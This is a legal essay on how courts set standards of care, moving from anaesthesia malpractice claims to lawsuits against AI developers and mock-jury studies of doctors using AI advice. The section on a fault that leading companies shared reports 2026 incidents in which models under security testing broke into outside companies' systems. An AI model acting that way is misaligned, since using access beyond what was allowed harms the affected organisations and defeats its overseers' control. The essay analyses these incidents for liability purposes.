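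This is strong evidence that doctors respond to the possibility of a lawsuit, and weaker evidence that lawsuits don't improve safety. The outcomes measured were mostly deaths and readmissions, which would miss a damaged nerve or a dosing error that the patient survived. Soldiers are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely than civilian doctors to earn a salary, which may give them less reason to order extra tests. The doctors had also trained in a profession that worries about malpractice, and many treated both soldiers, who could not sue, and families, who could, in the same week. A country that abolished malpractice suits might see larger changes after a generation of doctors had trained without them.

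### Changing the standard instead of the damages

The clearest evidence that courts can change practice comes from states that replaced the locality rule with a national standard of care. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, examined how often doctors in these states used certain treatments and diagnostic procedures. The gap between the state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 per cent after the change. For example, if doctors in a state had performed an operation on 20 in every 1,000 patients while the national rate was 30, the gap of 10 would have shrunk by 3 to 5.

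Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found the same convergence in county-level surgery rates. It was stronger in rural counties, where one would expect the old rule to have mattered most.

States changed their rules at different times, so a national trend towards uniform medicine can't easily explain the result. But a state could have dropped the locality rule because its doctors were already moving towards national practice, and a before-and-after comparison has trouble fully ruling that out. The studies also measured how much doctors did, not how well their patients fared. Moving towards the national rate improves a state's care only if the national rate is better.

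Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found some evidence that care improved in states whose reforms demanded more of doctors, and no evidence that it got worse where reforms arguably tolerated lower-quality care or capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the gains, such as fewer injuries to mothers in childbirth, appeared in areas where care had been poor. So a higher standard seems to have raised the worst care without changing the best. It makes sense that changing the standard would do more than changing the damages, because doctors can learn from a standard what to do differently, while a cap only limits what a patient can recover when they get it wrong.

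### How anaesthesia used its claims

Anaesthesia is the specialty that has most successfully turned past injuries into rules for treating later patients. In the early 1980s, American anaesthesiologists were expensive to insure. At Harvard Medical School's affiliated hospitals, which shared an insurer, they made up about 3 per cent of insured doctors but accounted for about 12 per cent of malpractice payments. In 1982 an ABC television documentary, *The Deep Sleep*, told viewers that 6,000 Americans a year would die or suffer brain damage in anaesthetic accidents.

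A Harvard committee led by the anaesthesiologist John Eichhorn studied the insurer's serious cases. The most common cause was that a patient had stopped breathing properly and nobody had noticed in time. In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring, which the committee published the following year. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. Ventilators needed an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit became disconnected. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in October 1986. From 1990 it also required a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the skin.

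By 1990 Frederick Cheney and his colleagues, some of whom also studied how much expert reviewers disagree, had collected 1,541 closed malpractice claims from insurers around the country. Of these, 522 involved breathing problems, and in 94 of those the doctor had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Doctors usually checked the tube's position by listening to the chest. In nearly half of the cases where the notes recorded this check, the doctor mistook another sound for breathing and concluded that the tube was in the right place. A carbon dioxide detector reveals the mistake within a few breaths, because the lungs give off the gas and the stomach doesn't.

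The weakness of the check was obvious when 94 cases were compared, but no single lawsuit could have shown it. A judge with one such case would have heard experts argue about whether the doctor had listened carefully enough, and might reasonably have cleared him because everyone relied on the same check.

The payments were a poor guide to fault. Cheney's group analysed 1,004 anaesthesia claims in 1989 and, as Studdert and colleagues recount, found no substandard care in about 40 per cent of them. Insurers had still paid 42 per cent of those claims. The files were useful because insurers had recorded in detail how each patient was harmed, regardless of fault.

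Deaths did fall, but researchers dispute by how much. The Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* put anaesthetic deaths at about 2 in 10,000 in the early 1980s and at 1 in 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthesiologist in New York, objected in 2002 that the lower figure did not describe ordinary hospital patients. In the hospitals he studied, anaesthesia contributed to the death of about 1 patient in 13,000. Some of the gap comes from which patients researchers count. Harvard's figures, for example, covered only fairly healthy patients, and very sick people die more often under anaesthesia whatever the monitoring.

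Insurance costs also fell. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2005 that anaesthesiologists paid an average premium of about $21,000, down from about $33,000 in 1985 after adjusting for inflation. Premiums depend on investment returns and state law as well as injuries, but other specialties faced steep increases in the early 2000s, so something particular to anaesthesia probably helped.

It is harder to say how much the monitoring standards contributed. Eichhorn counted 10 serious accidents among 757,000 healthy Harvard patients before the standards and 1 among 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about two-thirds, but if the risk had not changed, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no more than one of the eleven accidents in the later period. In 2006 Cheney's group found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, and that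 the arrival of the new monitors in the mid-1980s did not seem to affect the trend. Drugs, equipment and training had all improved over the same years.

A large Danish trial, published in 1993, randomly assigned 20,802 patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Doctors using the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death. The trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevent fatal accidents, since even at a rate of 1 death in 10,000 patients, each group would have had only about one. The case for the monitors therefore rests mostly on how they work. An oximeter warns of the failure that had killed people in the claims, and by the time anyone could have run a large enough trial, few anaesthetists would have agreed to work without the device.

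Some of the lessons also came from research outside the courts. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer who later helped write the Harvard standards, used a method borrowed from aviation to study 359 preventable incidents in anaesthesia, including ones that could have harmed a patient but did not. The claims added a financial reason to act, because the Harvard hospitals owned their insurer and money saved on accidents came back to them. This fits the view of Mello and colleagues that hospitals, not individual doctors, should carry the main liability for injuries on their premises.

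### The circle between courts and doctors

Once the American society had required oximeters, an expert could hardly testify that competent anaesthesiologists worked without them. The profession had written the standard that courts would hold it to. The lawyer Charles Foster, in *The Dangers Of Deferring To Doctors*, thinks this can become circular, because judges base decisions on what properly advised doctors do, and doctors do what they think judges expect.

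His example is *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), which concerned whether doctors must always get a court order before they stop artificial feeding for a patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness. Foster had represented an intervener who argued against the result. The UK Supreme Court gave significant weight to guidance from medical bodies, including the General Medical Council, but Foster says much of that guidance only restated what those bodies understood the law to require. The legal test is the patient's best interests, including social and emotional ones, and he thinks neither the judges nor the doctors had examined those interests properly, because each group thought it was the other's job.

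Foster accepts deference to doctors in negligence cases because judges can't be doctors, but defensive medicine can create a similar circle there. Suppose 40 per cent of emergency doctors scan every patient with a minor head injury because they fear being sued. Experts will then testify truthfully that scanning is common, which will frighten more doctors into doing it. Once 90 per cent order the scan, a court that follows custom will treat it as the standard of care, although nobody has shown that it helps patients. The Bolam test gives some protection, because a responsible minority can go on not scanning. The military study suggests that fear of being sued does lead to more testing, since doctors who could not be sued ordered far fewer tests. Evidence from the locality rule suggests that doctors do move towards the practice that courts point to.

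Evidence can break this circle if it doesn't come from usual practice or from guesses about what judges want. In reply to a reader, Foster noted that a doctor who departs from an authoritative, evidence-based guideline now needs a very good justification. Anaesthesia had such evidence, because its standards came from a study of how patients had been injured.

### Conditions for learning from claims

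Anaesthesia had three advantages that many other fields lack: it had many separate accidents to compare, each accident harmed a single patient, and the specialty kept working afterwards, so lessons from one accident could protect later patients. With only one misplaced tube to study instead of 94, reviewers could not have told whether the usual check was flawed or one doctor had made a mistake.

The injuries were also easy to see. When a healthy person goes in for a minor operation and never wakes up, the family knows that something went wrong. Many of the New York patients who never claimed may not have known that poor care had injured them, because such an injury can look just like the illness that brought them to hospital.

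It was also fairly easy to find the decision responsible, because only one or two people were in charge of the patient's breathing and they kept a minute-by-minute record. A missed diagnosis may involve several doctors over several months, which is probably one reason Studdert's reviewers agreed much less about those claims than about surgical ones.

Finally, insurers could pay for the injuries. Paying gave them a reason to keep the files, to let researchers read them and to want fewer accidents. A defendant facing damages far beyond its means has little such incentive, since an accident that bankrupted it would cost it as much as a larger one.

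Even with all these advantages, learning took years. Harvard's figures begin in 1976, but the monitoring standards date from 1985, after most of the accidents Eichhorn counted.

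## Holding AI developers to the practice of their peers

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer took reasonable care. The cases that have gone furthest concern chatbots, and judges have decided only which claims may go forward and in which courts. American law doesn't recognise AI development as a profession, so the general test of negligence applies. Other developers' practices are evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a jury may still find that all of them were careless.

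Most people who sue also claim that the chatbot is a defective product. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a defect, so its competitors' practice matters much less. This claim overlaps with negligence, because many courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, much as in Hand's formula. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

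### What courts have decided about chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let almost all of Garcia's claims go forward, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from Garcia's side. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design. She was not ready, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech.

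A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the company had been careless. AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI* reported an agreement to settle in January 2026. If that ended the case, no jury will decide the question either. A settlement sets no precedent, and other courts need not follow one trial judge. Section 230, an American statute, shields websites from liability for what their users post, but whether it covers text that a chatbot writes is an open question, according to National Law Review.

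Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denied the claims and blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In February 2026 a California court put the Raines' case and similar ones under joint management (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). Four of the first eight cases rely partly on negligence per se, according to a motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under that doctrine, breaking a safety statute counts as a breach of the standard of care, so a jury would not need to know what other developers do.

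The San Francisco Focal, a small local site, reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all.

One ruling in the federal case *Lyons v. OpenAI* has some bearing on the standard of care. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the case until the state courts had finished with theirs. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, one of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about. What OpenAI knew about users harming themselves may differ from what it knew about users harming others. The court in *Roe* took a similar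 approach to the invisible cracks.

Claimants have come closest to a professional standard in the litigation over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged her conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed her account in June 2025 without telling the police. The families filed seven negligence suits in April, Michigan Public (2026) reported. By November there were 41, including claims by the provincial government and the school district, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). The claimants say that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for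 notifying the police.

One claimant, a victim's husband, relied on a duty that California law places on psychotherapists. Under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a therapist whose patient threatens serious violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI's lawyers replied in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). They added that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school.

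OpenAI has argued similarly in Florida, where victims and families are suing over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It denies that it had a duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and that ChatGPT can be a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

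These denials have a downside for the company. If OpenAI is nothing like a therapist, it avoids the therapist's duty, but it also can't claim the right to be judged by professional opinion, as a therapist would be. If a court found that it owed the victims some duty, jurors could question whether its threshold for calling the police was reasonable, even if every other developer used the same one.

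### Three conditions for deferring to custom

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) thinks courts should defer to an occupation's customs when it meets three conditions. The work must depend on subjective judgment, because the field is an inexact art. Bad outcomes must be a serious risk whatever the practitioner decides. And the occupation must serve a vital social function, so that the public would suffer if fear of lawsuits drove practitioners away. Choi had argued earlier that ordinary software development meets all three conditions. In 2024 he doubted that AI did, because society could still manage without it and because he expected deep learning experts to agree more as their methods became more uniform.

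He also found that most of the judgment in building a model came early, when developers chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the training data, and that many simply reused other people's choices. This is now the most dated part of his account. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several later stages. After the first training run, developers strengthen the model with reinforcement learning and more specialised data. They decide whether to publish the model itself or only sell access to it, who gets access first, and how to use it inside the company. Competent developers disagree about these decisions, especially about publishing a model, since nobody can recall it afterwards. So the need for judgment is clearer now than in 2024, at least for these stages. Other parts of the work need much less judgment. For example, an engineer can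 check whether a test computer can reach the internet.

Bad outcomes are also common enough to meet Choi's condition. OpenAI said more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT questions about health, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If one in a million of them received a seriously dangerous answer each week, that would be 300 people a week, or more than 15,000 a year. A single dangerous answer would therefore be weak evidence that the developer had been careless, much as a fracture was weak evidence against Bolam's doctor. But unlike surgical patients, who accept a risk for their own benefit, the people who died in Tumbler Ridge had not accepted any risk.

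AI most plausibly fails Choi's requirement that the service be vital. Choi's concern is whether liability would leave people without something they need, and having hundreds of millions of users shows only that a service is popular. Ramakrishnan reports that the leading companies and their partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems, which doesn't suggest that supply is about to collapse. A hospital that had come to depend on an AI system to read scans could make a stronger case, but only for that use. On Choi's test, then, frontier developers as a group still don't qualify for deference in 2026, though they come closer than they did.

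### Strict liability or negligence

Choi prefers strict liability for the immediate future, but he expects courts to move away from it as AI becomes part of ordinary life. They would then judge developers by custom where experts can't agree, and by ordinary reasonable care where they can. A practical advantage of strict liability is that a court would not need to identify a developer's peers or decide what they do.

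Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, thinks ordinary negligence should remain the main law for these models because it is flexible enough for systems that act as tools, speakers and agents, and takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a new model would bring $100 million in benefits, including $20 million for its developer, and $30 million in expected harm even after careful testing. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model and would probably hold it back, although the release would leave society $70 million better off. Under negligence a careful developer would not pay for the harm, so it would release the model.

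But a negligence rule can also allow releases that do more harm than good. If the total benefit were only $25 million, the release would leave society $5 million worse off, and the careful developer would still earn its $20 million. A court could find the release itself careless, but negligence trials usually examine how a defendant did something, not whether it should have done it at all. So the choice between Choi and Ramakrishnan depends largely on how much of AI's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Choi thinks society could manage without AI, which implies that it would lose little if AI were slowed down, while Ramakrishnan puts more weight on what the public would lose.

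Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. The first is a malfunction doctrine for cases where claimants can't show what the developer did wrong. The second would widen the developer's duty of care to cover purely financial loss and emotional distress if a model behaved much as a person does when committing a serious wrong. Negligence law usually gives no compensation for these harms.

### Licensing the engineers

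Sharma (2025), in the *Washington University Law Review*, wants to make AI engineering a profession. Engineers would need standardised training and a licence to build commercial systems. They would have to follow mandatory technical and ethical standards, and a tribunal of their peers could end their careers for malpractice. Choi did not find AI engineering to be a profession, and doubted that professional liability would suit it because the field was immature and lacked agreed standards. Sharma thinks these are reasons to professionalise, because licensing would force engineers to agree on standards.

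Her main example comes from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients and predicting the spread of the disease. They built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. Researchers who later evaluated the tools found basic errors in how they were trained and tested, and concluded that none was ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using some. These would be easy malpractice cases because every competent practitioner recognises such errors, so no survey of experts would be needed.

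Licensing might also have mattered in the Tumbler Ridge case. If the claimants are right about the two employees, people with relevant experience recommended calling the police and the company decided not to. Sharma argues that a profession would give engineers grounds to refuse instructions that amount to malpractice, because they could point to a duty that their employer can't override. Medicine offers some support for this, since a hospital manager can't simply order a doctor to give a treatment the doctor thinks is dangerous.

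However, a doctor usually makes an identifiable decision about an identifiable patient, whereas hundreds of people work on a frontier model and executives decide when to release it. A licence would change that decision only if the law also required a licensed engineer to approve the release, as it often requires a civil engineer to approve the design of a bridge. Licensing could also reduce competition, a risk that Sharma acknowledges. At first, the tribunal would have to recruit most of its experts on frontier models from the few companies whose engineers it judged.

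### Finding the peers of a frontier developer

Under ordinary negligence, as under the Bolam test, a court would still need to learn what other developers do. By the reasoning in *Wilsher*, inexperience would not entitle a start-up that trains a frontier model to a lower standard. A court might use the EU's AI Act to decide which developers are its peers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is convenient, but a company could cross it years after the leaders did and still know far less than they do about the dangers.

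Ramakrishnan names five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), which is too few for tests of accepted practice to work well. If three of the five skip a precaution, skipping it is the majority practice, but it stops being so if one of them changes its mind. The eleven surgeons in *De Freitas* were about 1 per cent of their profession, whereas a single dissenting company would be 20 per cent of this group. If one company could count as a responsible body of opinion, the Bolam test would clear almost any defendant whose conduct a single competitor supported.

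A survey of individual engineers would be less informative than the Iowa researchers' survey of family physicians. A hundred family doctors in separate practices make roughly a hundred separate decisions, but a hundred engineers from five companies mostly follow five company policies, so their answers may provide little more information than five answers would. The survey could still reveal disagreement within companies, which would be useful in a case like Tumbler Ridge. To do so, it would need to be anonymous and ask engineers what they consider competent, not what their employer does.

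Practice also changes much faster in AI than in medicine. If AI claims took as long as American malpractice claims, a court might not hear a claim about a 2026 model until 2031. It would then have to reconstruct how several companies had tested systems they no longer sold, and many of the engineers would have moved to competitors. The case of Bowen Wan shows how quickly the evidence goes out of date. Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly guided her through stopping her medication. OpenAI withdrew the model she had used from its consumer app the next day. Her parents probably couldn't use the withdrawal to prove negligence, because it would count as a repair made after the harm.

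Independent experts would be hard to find. An academic who has never trained a frontier model can explain how such models work but may not know what the companies do. The people who do know usually work for a company, have recently left one, or depend on one for access. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests frontier models, is an obvious candidate. In August 2026 it published an investigation of a security test in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and an outside investigator needs a developer's cooperation to examine its records and systems. These ties don't make METR's findings wrong, and malpractice experts also belong to the profession they judge. But a court should know if a witness could lose access to every leading company by testifying against one.

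A judge could reduce the problem by ordering the company to open its records to a court-appointed expert. But other developers might still be unable to learn from them. OpenAI asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's full chat history sealed, arguing that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts. Anaesthesia became safer partly because insurers let researchers read their files, and researchers can't learn from a sealed record in that way.

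### Safety frameworks as evidence of custom

Developers have at least written down some of their intentions. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy describing the safeguards it would adopt as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. Like a hospital protocol written before an accident, these documents would be better evidence than an expert's memory.

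Developers' safety frameworks are better evidence of what developers think competent than of what they do. On 14 October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, mostly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that one accusation is that the company did not fulfil a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. If a framework can contain promises that its author doesn't keep, a court should ask for the test records as well. A broken promise could still count against the company under the American Law Institute's new definition, which depends on what peers regard as competent, because the promise shows what the company itself thought was needed.

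The frameworks also depend on one another. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. If several developers adopted such clauses, the least careful could lead the rest to weaken their safeguards. Each could then truthfully testify that it had followed custom, though *The T. J. Hooper* leaves a court free to reject that defence.

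Some claimants compare a developer's safeguards in one area with its safeguards in another. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rulebook for its models, makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection their daughter needed. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking but had not yet answered it in court when IBTimes UK reported on it. The Raines made a similar comparison involving conversations about self-harm.

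American courts usually admit a company's own rules as evidence but don't treat them as the standard of care, because doing so would penalise a company for demanding more of itself than the law does. The comparison with copyright is useful mainly for showing that a precaution was possible, but copied text is easier to detect than dangerous medical advice. A program can match copied text with the original, whereas whether advice about a drug is dangerous depends on the patient. The families would need an expert to say how well a medical rule would have worked and how many useful answers it would have blocked.

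Kierans and colleagues argue more broadly that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through the law of negligence. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. No company has to follow it, but Kierans and colleagues cite the tugboat case to argue that a court could hold a company to it by asking what was reasonable, not merely what was common.

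That case shows that a court can demand more than custom, but it doesn't show that a voluntary document has legal force. A jury may give such a document a lot of weight or none. It is also hard to tell when a developer has breached the NIST framework. Choi notes that NIST itself says the framework is not a checklist, and calls much of it underdetermined. A court could more easily use a specific voluntary standard, such as the anaesthesiologists' requirement to check blood pressure every five minutes, because anyone can tell whether a doctor followed it. So Kierans and colleagues are right that voluntary standards can matter in court, but current AI standards are mostly too vague to settle a case.

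They also argue that keeping thorough safety records protects responsible companies. They cite Decker and Rauhut, who interviewed judges, lawyers and insurers about the nuclear industry and found that documenting good governance can reduce a company's liability and make it easier to insure. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Both can be right, because a record of a danger helps the company's defence if it fixed the danger and helps the claimant if it did not.

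Suppose a test costs $500,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious flaw, which would then cost $2 million to repair. The expected cost of testing and repair is $900,000. An unrepaired flaw has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm without the test is $2 million, and the test is worth doing. But if claimants could prove negligence only 30 per cent of the time against a company that had never looked for the flaw, the company would expect to pay only $600,000 in damages and would save money by not testing. It would have a financial reason to test only if claimants could win more than 45 per cent of the time.

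Current cases give this some support. The Tumbler Ridge families rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI detected the conversations, and the states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Both would have had less to cite against a company that did no monitoring. Jurors may decide that failing to monitor was careless, but claimants would have to show what monitoring would have found.

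### A fault that leading companies shared

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under security testing had entered outside companies' systems. Including OpenAI, this happened to four of the five developers on Ramakrishnan's list. Several of the incidents were blamed on faulty test set-ups. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If one of the outside companies sued, the developer could answer that its leading competitors had made the same mistake.

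Under a pure Bolam test, the answer depends on how the court describes what the developer did. If the court treats the fault as a mistake in one set-up, the defence should fail. Bolam's doctor won because other psychiatrists thought it proper to leave a patient's limbs free, and it's hard to imagine an expert approving of connecting a test to a stranger's computers by accident. Four surgeons who each leave a swab inside a patient don't make that an accepted practice. By blaming the set-ups, the developers have more or less conceded that the connections were mistakes too.

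The defence is stronger if the claimant complains about an omission, such as failing to arrange an independent check of the set-up before the test. If none of the leading companies arranged such a check, omitting it was their common practice, and an expert could say in good faith that responsible developers thought their own checks were enough. Under pure Bolam, a court might then clear all of them, and each company would be safer if more of the others had made the same omission.

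*Bolitho* would let a judge examine the experts' reasons. They would have to explain why it made sense to trust the company's own checks when the test was meant to find out whether a model could break into computers. One possible answer is that outside checks take time, and slower testing could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed for longer. But this resembles cases where judges have rejected expert opinion, because the danger was plain, the precaution was cheap, and the people at risk had no part in the test.

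Under *The T. J. Hooper*, a jury could weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, without deferring to peer practice. Suppose an independent check costs $20,000 for each round of testing and an intrusion costs the outside company $5 million. The check is worth making if it prevents an intrusion in more than one round out of 250. The actual rate can't be calculated without knowing how many rounds the developers ran. But if each of the four companies had only one preventable intrusion, the rate would be as low as one in 250 only if they had run 1,000 rounds between them. The developers could fairly object that this calculation uses accidents nobody knew about when they set up the tests.

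That objection becomes weaker with each disclosure. A developer whose test went wrong before any other had reported a problem is a little like the anaesthetist who didn't know about invisible cracks, although the danger here was easier to imagine. One that made the same mistake after a competitor had explained it publicly is like a hospital that ignored the 1951 textbook. The dates of the disclosures could therefore matter more than the number of companies involved, and a court would have to judge each developer by what it could have known when it ran its test.

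A court could also count people other than AI developers as peers. Security professionals have long tested computer systems by trying to break into them, and they normally agree in writing with the owner which systems they may touch. A developer that runs similar tests with an AI model has taken on their kind of work, as a family doctor who treats a heart attack takes on a cardiologist's. The claimant could then call expert witnesses who don't depend on the leading AI companies, and the court would have many more than five firms to compare.

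Even so, the outside company might lose before the court considered any of this. If an intrusion exposed some data and took staff weeks to investigate but damaged nothing physical, the loss might be purely financial, which negligence law often does not compensate. Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care would cover this case, because breaking into someone else's computers is a crime when a person does it intentionally. A state can act without proving physical damage, and Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over its testing of autonomous agents.

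## Judging AI systems and the professionals who use them

Many people encounter AI through a professional who is already held to a standard of care, such as a radiologist who uses a program to help read a scan. If the program is wrong and the patient is harmed, the patient can sue the radiologist, and the court has hundreds of peers to compare the radiologist with. It then has to find out whether competent radiologists use such programs and how much they rely on them.

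### When a tool becomes expected

A new tool becomes part of the standard of care once competent peers would not work without it, as happened with the pulse oximeter in anaesthesia. How soon this happens depends on the legal test. Suppose an AI reading adds $20 to the cost of a scan and catches one serious mistake in every 2,000 scans, and each such mistake would cost the patient $200,000. The reading avoids $100 of expected harm per scan, so Hand's formula would require it even if only one hospital in ten had bought the program. A court that follows custom would not require it until most hospitals had bought the program. In England, the Bolam test could protect a radiologist who worked without it even after that.

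A doctor whose hospital has installed an AI program may be blamed for following it or for ignoring it. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that the law favours standard treatment whatever the program recommends. A doctor who follows unusual advice has departed from the standard if the patient is harmed, while one who gives the usual treatment has a good defence even if the program was right. On this view the program is useful mainly for confirming what the doctor already planned to do, and patients miss out on better treatment whenever its unusual advice is right. In a 2025 interview with Medical Economics, Gerke still called confirmation the safest use, but said jurors might come to see following the program as the reasonable choice.

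Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to test these predictions, so the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public, and in one experiment doctors, judge an invented lawsuit. Their answers matter outside court too, because liability also influences which programs hospitals adopt and developers create, according to *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021).

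### Mock jurors on following and ignoring advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited in March 2020. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted a program that the hospital used routinely. The program recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

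Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the case, so the researchers recruited 248 physicians from four German university hospitals as well as members of the German public. The average ratings were:

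| Dose given | Program's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the program's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Participants rated a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the program's advice higher than one who gave the standard dose against it, the opposite of what Price, Gerke and Cohen would have expected. Ratings of the four decisions fell in the same order in the newer American sample, but following the advice raised them by only 0.42 points and giving the standard dose by 0.29. The smaller effects may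 reflect changing attitudes or a different sample, since the newer study excluded nearly half of its American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that participants judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice as equally reasonable. Their test was lenient, because it counted any difference below half a standard deviation as equal. In the American sample that is about 0.8 points, more than the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated decisions. Their estimate of the difference is more precise, and suggests that accepting unusual advice lowers a doctor's rating little or not at all and may raise it by up to a third of a point.

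The physicians judged the doctor less harshly than the public did, and they rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. But all these groups were rating a short written story. A real court would hear an oncologist explain what five times the usual dose does to a patient, and that testimony might matter more than the program's recommendation.

### Radiologists who overrule a program

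Neither study included a doctor working without an AI program. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues included one in an experiment that Garris (2025) describes in *Fault Lines*. More than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the story did not mention AI, 56 per cent sided with the patient. When a program had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the program had found the bleed, nearly 75 per cent sided with the patient. A program that agrees with the radiologist therefore seems to offer little legal protection, while one that correctly disagrees seems to weaken the radiologist's defence considerably.

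Telling participants about the program's errors helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the program had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the program wrongly clears a scan. When a radiologist overrules a warning, the more useful figure is how often the warnings are false. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the program flags 27 of them along with 63 healthy patients. Seventy per cent of its 90 warnings are false, so a radiologist who dismisses one is more likely to be right than wrong, but jurors see only the cases in which the radiologist was wrong.

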